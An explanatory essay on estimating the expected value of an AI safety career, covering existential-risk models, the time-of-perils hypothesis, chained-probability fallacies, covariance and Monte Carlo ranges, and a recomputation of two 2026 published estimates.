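
Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day, but only for this weekend, should do a great deal to stay safe, because a long life may follow. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did this weekend, so they might as well enjoy the weekend.

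A higher estimate of the risk per century, *r*, can therefore raise or lower the value of reducing that risk. The main part of the gain is proportional to *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1), which is largest when *r* is 1/*N*. If the period of peril lasts ten centuries, this gain is largest at a risk of 10% per century. At 20% it is about 30% smaller, and at 50% it is one-fortieth as large.

### Small cuts that aren't small

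Thorstad uses the same reasoning against Bostrom's 100 million lives. Bostrom gets that figure by multiplying a 1 in 100 million cut in risk by all the lives of the next billion years, but averting one catastrophe doesn't protect people from later ones. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk has to average less than about two in a million per century. Many of the people who quote such figures put this century's risk at 15–20%, about 100,000 times as high. The cut that looks tiny would therefore have to be enormous, and future generations would have to maintain it for a billion years.

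The value of averting a catastrophe also depends on the other risks in the same century. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Their most favourable model put the cost at 12.5 cents to $5 per year of life. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because many of the people the programme saves from a pandemic would then die of something else. If the programme lowers the biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250 to $1,000, above the $100 benchmark for global health. At a total risk of 1% per century, it would be $50 or less, which is still below the benchmark.

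The correction is sound and belongs in any estimate that multiplies a microdoom by 10¹⁶ lives. How much it matters for AI safety depends on whether the other risks stay high after people learn to control advanced AI.

### Will the risk fall?

*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect existential risk to fall, starting with the hope that humanity will become wiser. For example, countries might learn to act as one. A country with 5% of the world's population, acting alone, has reason to care about at most 5% of the people at risk, so unity could make existential risk at most 20 times as important to it. The time of perils hypothesis requires a much larger fall in risk than that would explain.

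Greater wealth is a better reason to expect the risk to fall. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher in economics, built a model in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend enough on safety to push the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments but objects that the model's risk comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also send them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but pessimists usually complain that they spend far too little.

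Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but this would hardly change the total existential risk. Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century and total existential risk at 1 in 6. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile AI that controlled Earth. Thousands of settlements around distant stars might be much harder to destroy, but they would take millennia to build.

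The paper sets aside a fourth reason in a footnote, and it is the most important one for a career in AI safety. AI that people can control might itself end the perilous period by detecting pandemics early, preventing wars or speeding up research on defences. The blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* relies on this possibility. It assumes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity would achieve it if saved from one catastrophe. Together, these assumptions lower the value of averting the catastrophe by a factor of 100, which is small compared with a future of 10³⁰ lives or more.

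One reader of the post replied that this makes the argument much more demanding, because it now requires a technology that is both extremely dangerous and, in the right hands, able to remove every other danger. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible will reject this. Someone who already puts the risk from AI at 10% has less reason to, since they believe machines could be powerful enough to defeat all of humanity. They still have to explain why the risk would stay low for thousands of centuries. A stable world government run with the help of AI might keep it low, but that government might also be the kind of permanent and terrible regime that counts as a catastrophe.

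### How probable does the time of perils have to be?

A small chance that the risk falls can dominate the average, because the gain is so much larger if it does. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century, for a gain of *f* × *v*, and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century, for a gain of 2,000 × *f* × *v*. The expected gain is about 21 × *f* × *v*, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, argues on these grounds that critics have to show that a very valuable future is vanishingly improbable, not just unlikely.

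Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replies that nobody is entitled to 1% by default. The versions of the hypothesis that produce the largest values combine four claims:

- risk is now 10–20% per century
- it will fall within a few centuries
- it will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000
- it will then stay low for a million or a billion years, without exception

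There are countless equally specific stories about the distant future, and since they exclude one another, most must have tiny probabilities. Yetter-Chappell answered that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works. He also pointed out that the original paper had called the evidence for a time of perils inconclusive, which does not show that its probability is negligible.

Readers had already debated the starting probability in the comments on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. One reasoned that risk must have been low for most of history, or humanity wouldn't be here, and that if it is high now, neither staying high nor falling again would be especially surprising. Another objected that a short peril followed by very low risk is only a small part of the cases in which risk falls, and that risks which rise and fall at random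 could easily stay high for a long time. The first accepted that this might justify 90% to 99.9% confidence against the hypothesis, but not the many more nines that critics need. The starting probability would then be between 0.1% and 10%, before considering any evidence about AI.

The risk also doesn't have to fall suddenly. A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* noted that the future can be enormously valuable if the risk in the *N*th century is proportional to 1/*N*. If the risk is 20% in the first century, 10% in the second, 6.7% in the third and so on, humanity can expect to survive for more than 400,000 of the next ten million centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20%.

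Much of the disagreement is about how fast probabilities shrink as the imagined future gets safer. Each tenfold drop in *q* makes surviving this century ten times as valuable. The safest futures therefore dominate the result if an estimator's probabilities shrink by less than a factor of ten with each such drop, and hardly matter if they shrink by more. Nobody has data that could settle this for risks of one in a million per century. An estimator who lets the safest futures dominate also has to decide whether tiny chances of vast value should count in full.

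### How long does an effect last?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney treats the problem as one of whether the difference an action makes will persist. Longtermism is the view that the most important effects of today's major decisions are those on the far future. Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One provides 10,000 years of healthy life now, and the other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumes that people afterwards spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and that each year there is a probability *r* that some event cancels the difference the spending made, such as a later extinction or a recovery that would have happened anyway.

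The expected benefit after *t* years is multiplied by *e*^(−*rt*), so it lasts 1/*r* years on average. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of both the speed of expansion and the time available, and adding up the benefits over time makes their total roughly proportional to:

*(speed of expansion)³ ÷ r⁴*

Halving *r* therefore makes the long-term option about 16 times as valuable. Tarsney finds that this option has the higher expected value if *r* is below 0.0135% per year, or about 1.3% per century. At that rate, the effect lasts about 7,400 years on average.

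Thorstad assumes that settlers need about a thousand years to fill a planet before they travel five light-years to the next one, which makes expansion 20 times slower. The threshold then drops to about 0.15% per century, or an average persistence of 69,000 years. Digital minds designed to expand might not wait a thousand years at each stop, and Thorstad accepts that their populations could grow very differently from human ones. Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well if the aim is simply to maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world its advantage comes almost entirely from minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

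A century is too coarse a unit for work on AI, which may matter only in the next few years. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report by Arvo Muñoz Morán for Rethink Priorities, generalises Ord's model to years and lets both the risk and the value of a year change over time. The value of the future is each year's value multiplied by the chance of surviving to the end of that year, summed over all years. In the model, an action lowers the risk by a fraction *f* for a chosen number of years.

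In one worked example, the annual risk is 0.2229% for the first 100 years (20% over the century) and 0.01% after that, and the model stops after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like today's. As a rough check, the action raises the chance of survival by about 5 × 0.11%, or 0.56 percentage points, and multiplying this by the value of the future, about 5,100 years, gives the same answer. Averting one microdoom is worth nearly two days of the whole world's life, or about 41 million years of individual life.

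Muñoz Morán runs the model for 20 combinations of risk and growth. The table shows the value of lowering the risk by 0.01% of its level for five years, measured in years of the present world.

| Risk over time | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Growth up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
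| Two perilous periods | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential fall to a floor | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 203 |

The first entry is again *f* × *v*, but with five years instead of a century. The highest entry is about 100 million times larger. In the time of perils, changing from constant value to cubic growth multiplies the result by about six million, while adding a second perilous period lowers it by less than a fifth. The assumption about how value grows therefore matters more than the assumption about the pattern of risk, and an estimator who considers only the latter will overlook it.

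The estimate is most sensitive to persistence when persistence is short. Assuming a time of perils and constant value, an effect that lasts 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts five, but extending it from 50 years to 500 only slightly more than doubles its value, because by then most of the danger has passed. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions lower the risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else would often have done the same thing later. An estimator who has already applied a counterfactual share to account for replacement by others would count it twice by also shortening the persistence.

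The report's figures may be too low for anyone who expects lasting safety. Even a later risk of 0.01% a year would give humanity less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of surviving another million years. But cubic growth requires people to keep spreading through space in every direction, which nobody has shown to be possible.

### Does creating more people count?

All the larger figures depend on the assumption that adding happy people to the world is good. On the total view in population ethics, the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so it would be a vast loss if 10 trillion good lives never came to exist. Others hold that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself. On that view, the lives of future generations are left out of the calculation, and averting one microdoom is worth roughly 8,000 lives of people alive today. Thorstad assumes the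 total view throughout to show that his objections don't depend on rejecting it.

Some people who are unsure which view is right weight each view by how likely they think it is. If 10 trillion future lives are at stake, a 10% credence in the total view makes one microdoom worth about a million lives, over 100 times the figure when only people alive today are counted. This treats a life as the same unit under both views, which is controversial.

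Some people believe that preventing terrible lives matters but creating good ones doesn't. On this view, humanity's survival could have negative value, since the future would almost certainly contain some terrible lives. Someone who holds this view might still work on AI safety to prevent the worst futures rather than to keep humanity going.

### How good would the future be?

Even on the total view, the number of future lives must be multiplied by their average quality. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the future is good (+1), a 30% chance that it is neutral (0) and a 10% chance that it is bad (−1). Its expected quality is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so survival is worth half as much as it would be if the future were certain to be good. If the bad future scored −6 instead of −1, the expected value would be zero. The models above don't include this adjustment because every surviving year in them has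 a positive value.

The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on what would exist after it. An AI that replaced humanity might create conscious minds with good or bad lives. If that world were worth 0.2 on the same scale, preventing the catastrophe would gain 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If it were worth −0.2, the gain would be 0.7.

*Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series by MacAskill and colleagues, separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future is if it does. The essays argue that a surviving future may well fall far short of the best possible one, and that people who care about the long term have paid too little attention to this. If, for example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future would achieve 10% of the best possible value, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point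 adds 0.001, while raising the quality of a surviving future by one point adds 0.008.

Quality could still be much harder to improve, because people disagree about what a good future is and later generations may undo whatever this one achieves. A tenfold cut for quality is also small next to the other uncertainties about the far future. The cut matters more for choosing a research topic. Someone who accepts the figures above would have a reason to study, for instance, what values AI systems should have or how to stop a small group from using them to seize power, even if other topics prevent more extinctions.

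### Why some analysts stop at microdooms

Some analysts leave out the last factor and report the result in microdooms. Two people who think the future could hold 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ lives will disagree about a career's value in lives, but they can agree that one job averts two microdooms and another averts one. If both jobs lower the same risk over the same period, both people will value the first job twice as highly. The unit is less useful for comparing AI safety with causes like malaria prevention, because that comparison requires a value in lives or money.

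Expressing estimates in microdooms also obscures disagreement about how long the risky period lasts. Most forecasts of catastrophe run to 2100, so an estimate based on them gives the reduction in risk by 2100, but a microdoom is defined in terms of the probability that an existential catastrophe *ever* happens. If the danger ends this century, the two reductions are nearly the same. If the risk stays at 20% per century for nine more centuries, humanity has only a 13% chance of surviving them, so a one-in-a-million cut in this century's risk lowers the total by only 0.13 microdooms. If the risk never falls, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, and no career averts any microdooms, even one that delays the catastrophe by centuries. An estimate in microdooms should therefore state the date by which a catastrophe must happen to count.

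## Multiplying the steps without error

Once every step has a number, only the multiplication is left, and the rule behind it has no exceptions. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

*P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)*

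The chain rule gives the chance that every step succeeds. Suppose 1,000 students apply to a training programme. Of these, 200 get in, 100 of the 200 do useful research, and 30 of the 100 see an AI company adopt their results. An applicant's chance of all three is 200/1,000 × 100/200 × 30/100. The 200s and 100s cancel, which leaves 30/1,000, or 3%. They cancel however strongly the steps influence one another, as long as each fraction counts only the people who passed every earlier step.

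People still get wrong answers from the rule because they put the wrong numbers into it. Some common mistakes make the product too low and others make it too high.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. The stages went from an early free-for-all, through the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, to the final count of delegates. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver put the overall chance at 2%. His estimate was still only 12 or 13% in early January, according to Morris (2016) in *Fortune*, but Trump went on to win the nomination.

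Trump's nomination alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because improbable things do happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI safety organization MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), objected mainly to the probabilities for the last two stages. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's original figures for the last two stages implied at most 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. A candidate who has survived four stages that should have eliminated him is probably much stronger than he looked, so the last two probabilities should have been something like 80% and 90%.

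Yudkowsky called this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy and traced it to a few habits. People use unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even those who know the rule find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier steps happened. People also forget that there may be other routes to the outcome that don't require every listed step. They are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so anyone who wants a low answer can get one by adding steps.

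The table shows how much that reluctance matters in a long chain.

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

"Probably" can mean 80% or 95%, and few people could justify choosing one over the other for a step they have never seen happen. Over ten steps, though, using 95% instead of 80% for each step raises the product from 11% to 60%.

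Silver later suggested that his starting estimate should have been 10–12%. That would take an average of about 69% per stage instead of 50%, so a modest correction to each stage changes the result sixfold. Silver also admitted that he hadn't built a real statistical model, and Wang (2016) agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. The 50% figures were a pundit's guesses, and splitting the question into six parts made them look more rigorous than they were.

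### When is a long chain sound?

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a forecast that matters directly for career estimates. He split the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises and arrived at about 5%. Nate Soares of MIRI made the same charge against this forecast in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, arguing that anyone who tries to be reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for the three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

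Soares also tested himself, and his probabilities multiplied to 77% when he used three steps and 69% when he used six. A consistent forecaster would have got the same answer both times. Anyone can repeat this test on their own chain, and the gap between the two answers roughly measures how much the result depends on how they divided the question.

Carlsmith answered that some claims really do need many things to go right. For example, a forecaster should multiply to estimate the tiny chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He also thought three steps were about the minimum for his argument, since powerful AI has to arrive, controlling it has to be difficult, and people have to fail to do it.

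Yudkowsky also criticized an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, pointed out that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating a frozen person's brain would be too expensive, because a society able to scan the brain would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered physical revival and put its probability below 0.1%. He had wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add obstacles. He conceded that it is hard to take account of a surprise that hasn't happened, and that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

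Kaufman defends the method in general by comparing it to a conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of visitors will complete each step towards a purchase. Such estimates work fairly well, and much better than a single guess at the overall rate. The comparison supports the early steps of a career estimate well, but the later steps much less, because there are no counts of how many people complete them.

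A critic of a chained estimate has to identify a step that isn't necessary or a conditional probability that is too low. The chain's length and a low result aren't good reasons to reject it, because the multiplication is valid. Yudkowsky's case against the practice consisted of two examples. For AI risk, conditional probabilities that are too low are probably a bigger problem than unnecessary steps. Carlsmith doubted that he had missed many routes to catastrophe, since nearly all the stories he knew of involved most of his premises.

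A recent dispute shows how much the conditional probabilities can matter. A philosophy blogger estimated the risk from misaligned AI with the following steps:

- people build AI that could seize power (90%)
- ordinary training fails to make it safe (30%)
- better alignment methods fail too (30%)
- nobody shuts it down for good after a near miss (40%)
- it is able to defeat humanity (80%)

The product is 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had conditioned each step on the ones before it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying so isn't enough. The blogger had defended his numbers partly by taking an outside view of each step, giving it a general level of doubt without picturing a world where the earlier steps have happened. Harms showed that this habit can also push a risk up. Someone who gives humanity a "reasonable" 99% chance of surviving AI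 in each of the next 100 years ends up with a 63% chance of doom.

The blogger's third step is the easiest to question. If ordinary training has already failed, alignment is harder than he expected, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising that step from 30% to 60% doubles the total to 5.2%. If the failure of ordinary training also raises the fourth step from 40% to 60%, the total is 7.8%, three times the original, and the value of a career in safety research triples as well.

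Harms also raised the possibility that people misuse an AI that does what they want. The blogger had put that risk at a separate 8%, so his estimate of the total risk from AI was much higher than 2.6%.

### Stories and lists that raise a probability

People who refuse to break a claim into steps have the opposite problem. The probability that two things both happen, called a conjunction, can never be higher than the probability of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge it to be higher anyway, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example described a woman named Linda as outspoken and deeply concerned with social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

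Experts made the same error about their own subject. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their answers averaged 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. Their answers averaged 0.47%, more than three times as high, although the second event is only one way the first could happen. The invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

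People can make this error when planning careers. Tversky and Kahneman noted that when people imagine scenarios, they judge an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, to be more likely than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. Suppose a student expects to finish a degree, get into a fellowship, find a post, and publish work that a company adopts, each with an 80% chance if the previous steps succeed. Every step sounds likely, but the plan has only a 41% chance of success. Writing down the steps corrects the student's optimism, though it can mislead a sceptic.

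Thinking in numbers of people rather than percentages also helps. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group.

Listing alternative routes can inflate a probability too. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) reports that people judge an event more probable when someone breaks it down into the ways it could happen. Fox and Birke's *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* found this among lawyers, who gave higher probabilities to trial outcomes described in more detail. If six independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 98%.

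An enthusiast could overestimate a research career's chance of success by listing many routes to it and treating them as independent. A person's work might produce a new technique, a useful test, a warning, a well-trained student, a better law or a new organisation. If each has a 10% chance and the six are independent, the chance of at least one is 47%. But the six aren't independent, because they all require the person to be good at the work. If there is only a 15% chance of that, the chance of at least one can't be above 15%, however many routes are listed.

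Estimating the opposite outcome separately is a useful check. Soares gave an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%) and researchers are competent and careful (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Someone who accepted both this and Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe would have 72.5% unaccounted for, far more than the 5% in dispute. At least one of the chains must therefore leave out some ways of reaching its outcome. Carlsmith thought it was the survival chain, because humanity might survive with less time or less careful researchers.

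### Factors that move together

The chain rule applies to probabilities. A career estimate also multiplies quantities, such as the level of risk and the share of it that research removes. People usually use an average for each, but multiplying the averages does not always give the average of the product.

Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and research averts 20% of that risk. If it is hard, the risk is 60%, but research averts only 0.5% of it.

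| | Easy world | Hard world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 2% | 60% | 31% |
| Share of the risk that research averts | 20% | 0.5% | 10.25% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

The expected reduction is 0.35 percentage points. Multiplying the two averages gives 31% × 10.25%, or 3.2 percentage points, which is nine times too high. This calculation assumes that the danger is great and that research works well against it, but those conditions don't occur together in either of the two possible worlds.

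The exact relationship is:

*average of the product = product of the averages + covariance*

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the easy world, the risk is 29 percentage points below its average and the share averted is 9.75 percentage points above its average. In the hard world, both differences have the opposite sign. The covariance is −0.29 × 0.0975, or about −2.8 percentage points. Adding this to 3.2 gives the earlier figure of 0.35 when the calculation uses unrounded values.

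Dependence can also make the product of averages too low. Some people expect companies to solve the easy version of the problem without help, in which case independent research would matter mostly in the hard world. If research averts 0.5% of the risk in the easy world and 20% in the hard one, the expected reduction is 6 percentage points, almost twice the product of the averages. A standard discount therefore can't correct for dependence. Anyone making an estimate has to decide which factors are correlated and in which direction.

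The estimator can avoid this error by describing a few possible worlds, filling in every factor separately for each, multiplying within each world, and then averaging the results, weighted by each world's probability. Here is the same example, extended to one person's contribution. It assumes that powerful AI arrives sooner in the hard world, so the field does less research in total and ten years of one person's work make up a larger share of it. For simplicity, it credits everyone with the average effect per year.

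| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Reduction from all research, in microdooms | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Total researcher-years | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| One person's share (10 years) | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| One person's reduction, in microdooms | 2 | 6 |

The expected value is 4 microdooms, but multiplying the averages of all three factors (31%, 10.25% and 0.125%) gives about 40. Including the third factor therefore makes the error slightly worse.

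Working this way can also show which disagreements don't matter. In the first table, the expected reduction is between 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points whatever the odds of an easy world, so two people who disagree about how hard the problem is should still nearly agree about the value of research. With the product of the averages, raising the odds of an easy world from 50% to 80% lowers the result from 3.2 to 2.2 percentage points, which makes the disagreement look important.

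Carlsmith suggested a similar approach for probabilities: making any fact that affects several steps a premise of its own. Silver's forecast could have started with the chance that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, then given separate odds for each stage depending on whether he was. For AI safety, the facts most likely to affect several factors are how hard alignment is, how soon powerful AI arrives, and how carefully companies and governments behave. Three or four scenarios are usually enough, provided their probabilities add up to 100% and the factors are roughly independent within each scenario.

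### Why use ranges instead of single numbers?

The factors within each scenario are still uncertain, and using a single number for each one hides how uncertain the result is. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how misleading this can be. The paper is about why no one has found any sign of intelligent life elsewhere. People usually estimate how common such life is by multiplying several factors, much as in career estimates.

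In a toy example from Sandberg and colleagues, the chance that intelligent life arises around a given star is the product of nine factors. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1, and the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 stars with intelligent life on average, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When each factor was allowed to vary over its full range, the galaxy came out empty 21% of the time, because several factors were sometimes low at once, which made the product tiny.

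They got the 21% from a Monte Carlo simulation, the method behind Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model. A computer draws a random value from each factor's range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how likely answers of different sizes are. Scientists use the method in many fields. *A reference Earth model for the heat producing elements and associated geoneutrino flux* (2013), for example, estimates how much uranium a layer of the Earth's crust contains by multiplying random draws for the layer's mass and uranium concentration.

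Using ranges doesn't necessarily change the expected value. In the toy example, the mean number of stars with life is 100 either way, because the factors are independent and 0.1 is the true mean of each. In practice, however, a best guess is often closer to the median than to the mean. Suppose two independent factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 100, and an estimator picks 10 as a middle value for both, giving a product of 100. The four possible products are 1, 100, 100 and 10,000, so the median is 100, but the mean is about 2,550.

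The mean of such a product lies far above the median because several high factors together can make the result thousands of times the median, while low factors can only bring it close to zero. Sandberg and colleagues also drew values at random from published estimates of each factor used to calculate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The median result was 100 and the mean was 53 million.

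Career estimates can be just as lopsided. Suppose five independent factors each have a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a 90% chance of lying between a tenth of the best guess and ten times the best guess. The mean of their product is then about 130 times the median, and only about 6% of draws exceed the mean. If the ranges run from a third of the best guess to three times it, the mean is only three times the median.

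The study of the Earth's crust recommends the median for describing the centre of a skewed distribution, but an expected value requires the mean, as in the Pareto model of researchers. The mean depends mostly on the highest draws, which come from the part of each range that the estimator knows least about. Wider ranges around the same median also raise the mean, so an estimator who knows less gets a higher expected value. This makes the largest estimates especially prone to the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate the option with the highest estimate.

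Some of the highest draws may be impossible, and those have to be excluded. If the best guess for the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the tenfold range above goes up to 100%, and one draw in twenty is higher still. A simulation also doesn't account for dependence automatically. In the example of the easy and hard worlds, if it draws the level of risk and the share averted independently, it will return 3.2 percentage points, however many times it runs. It has to draw the world first and then take both values from that world.

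### A checklist for someone else's chain

- Rewrite the chain as numbers of people or possible worlds out of 1,000. Does each step count only the cases that passed all the earlier ones?
- For each step, ask whether the outcome could still happen if that step failed. If it could, the chain needs another branch.
- Merge two neighbouring steps and estimate the combined step afresh. A very different answer means that the division into steps is driving the result.
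- Estimate the chance of the opposite outcome separately. Do the two add up to about 100%?
- If the estimate adds up several routes to success, look for a requirement that they all share.
- Would learning the true value of one factor change your guess about another? If so, look for separate scenarios.
- Check whether each number is a mean or a median, and whether any range includes impossible values.
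- In a simulation, find out how much of the mean comes from the top 1% of draws. If it is most of the mean, examine the assumptions behind those draws before anything else.

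## Two estimates from 2026 recomputed

In April 2026, two people published estimates of how much good a person does by working on AI safety. One, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, posted a calculator on the Effective Altruism Forum. The other wrote a shorter post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Both showed their inputs, so anyone can redo the multiplication.

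### The calculator line by line

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* gives a deliberately cautious estimate of the value of AI safety work for a student choosing between it and starting a company to donate the profits. It assumes that a graduate starts work in May 2029 and stops when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can, arrives around the start of 2033. Discounted for inexperience, those 3.6 years count as 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.7 years of average research.

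The table multiplies the student's stated inputs, using the formula for reduction per doubling.

| Input | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | 0.0075 |
| Effect of extra research, at 5% per doubling | 0.074 | 0.00056 |
| Graduate's share of all research | 1.7 ÷ 15,000 | 0.063 microdooms |
| Counterfactual share | 30% | 0.019 microdooms |
| People at stake | 90 billion | 1,700 lives |
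| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | $6.8 million |

The 90 billion can be reconstructed from the student's assumptions. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance per generation that something other than AI ends humanity, the expected number of future people is 3.3 billion ÷ 0.02 = 165 billion. The student assumes an AI catastrophe has only a 50% chance of being permanent, which halves this to 82.5 billion. Adding the 8 billion people alive today gives 90.5 billion.

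The 15,000 is roughly the number of person-years that a field of 1,100 people would work over seven years if it grew by 21% a year. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which lists organisations and estimates how many people at each work on safety, is the source for both the 1,100 and the 21%. The 21% applies only to technical research, while policy and advocacy work grew roughly linearly.

The count is rough. One academic commented that it misses many people who work on safety at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. An employee of one listed research centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 people belonged in the count. The technical list also includes one organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. If the field is actually twice as large as the count, the graduate's share and the final result are half as large.

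### Why is the published result twice as high?

The student reports $13.6 million, almost exactly double the $6.8 million in the table. In a comment under the post, the student gives the reduction per doubling as 7%, not 5%. Using 7% would raise the result to $9.6 million, which closes less than half of the gap. Leaving out the 50% chance that a catastrophe is permanent would raise it to $13.1 million, but would also raise the number of people at stake from 90 billion to 173 billion. Making both changes gives $18.5 million, which is too high, so the gap remains unexplained.

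One of the post's sensitivity tests is also wrong. In the student's main estimate, a person would have to donate $5.1 million a year to match the research career. The student says that lowering the reduction per doubling to 3% cuts this to $1 million, but going from 5% to 3% should cut it only to about $3 million. The student may have started from 7% and kept the lower probability of catastrophe from the previous test, which would give $1.1 million, but the post doesn't confirm this.

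In the previous test, the student replaces 0.75% with the superforecasters' 0.38%, and the headline figure falls to about $2.5 million. The arithmetic is right, but the superforecasters were estimating the chance of extinction, which is always permanent, so anyone using their figure should drop the 50% discount and count 173 billion people. The lower probability and the larger population almost cancel, and the result falls by only 3%.

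### The discount on malaria donations

The student compares research with donations to GiveWell's recommended charities, many of which prevent malaria. If AGI comes soon, a donation may do less good than it appears to, so the calculator divides the future into three scenarios.

| Scenario | Probability | Share of the donation's value that remains | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives and goes well | 28.5% | 10% | 2.9% |
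| AI catastrophe | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| No AGI yet | 71.3% | 100% | 71.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 74% |

In the first scenario, AI soon ends poverty and malaria, so the child would have survived without the donation. The student still counts 10% of the donation's value because ending them would take time, but admits to making up that number. In the second, the child dies in the catastrophe about two years later instead of living another 58 years. Dividing $4,000 by 0.74 gives an effective cost of about $5,400 per life.

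A donor therefore has to give more to match the researcher. Dividing $13.6 million by 0.74 gives $18.4 million, and spreading that over 3.6 years gives the headline $5.1 million a year. The same steps applied to the recomputed $6.8 million give $2.5 million a year.

The first scenario is weaker than it looks. AI that arrives in 2033 can't save a child who would have died of malaria in 2030, so a donation made in 2029 isn't redundant. A donor who sees AGI arrive can also stop giving to malaria charities and spend the money on something else.

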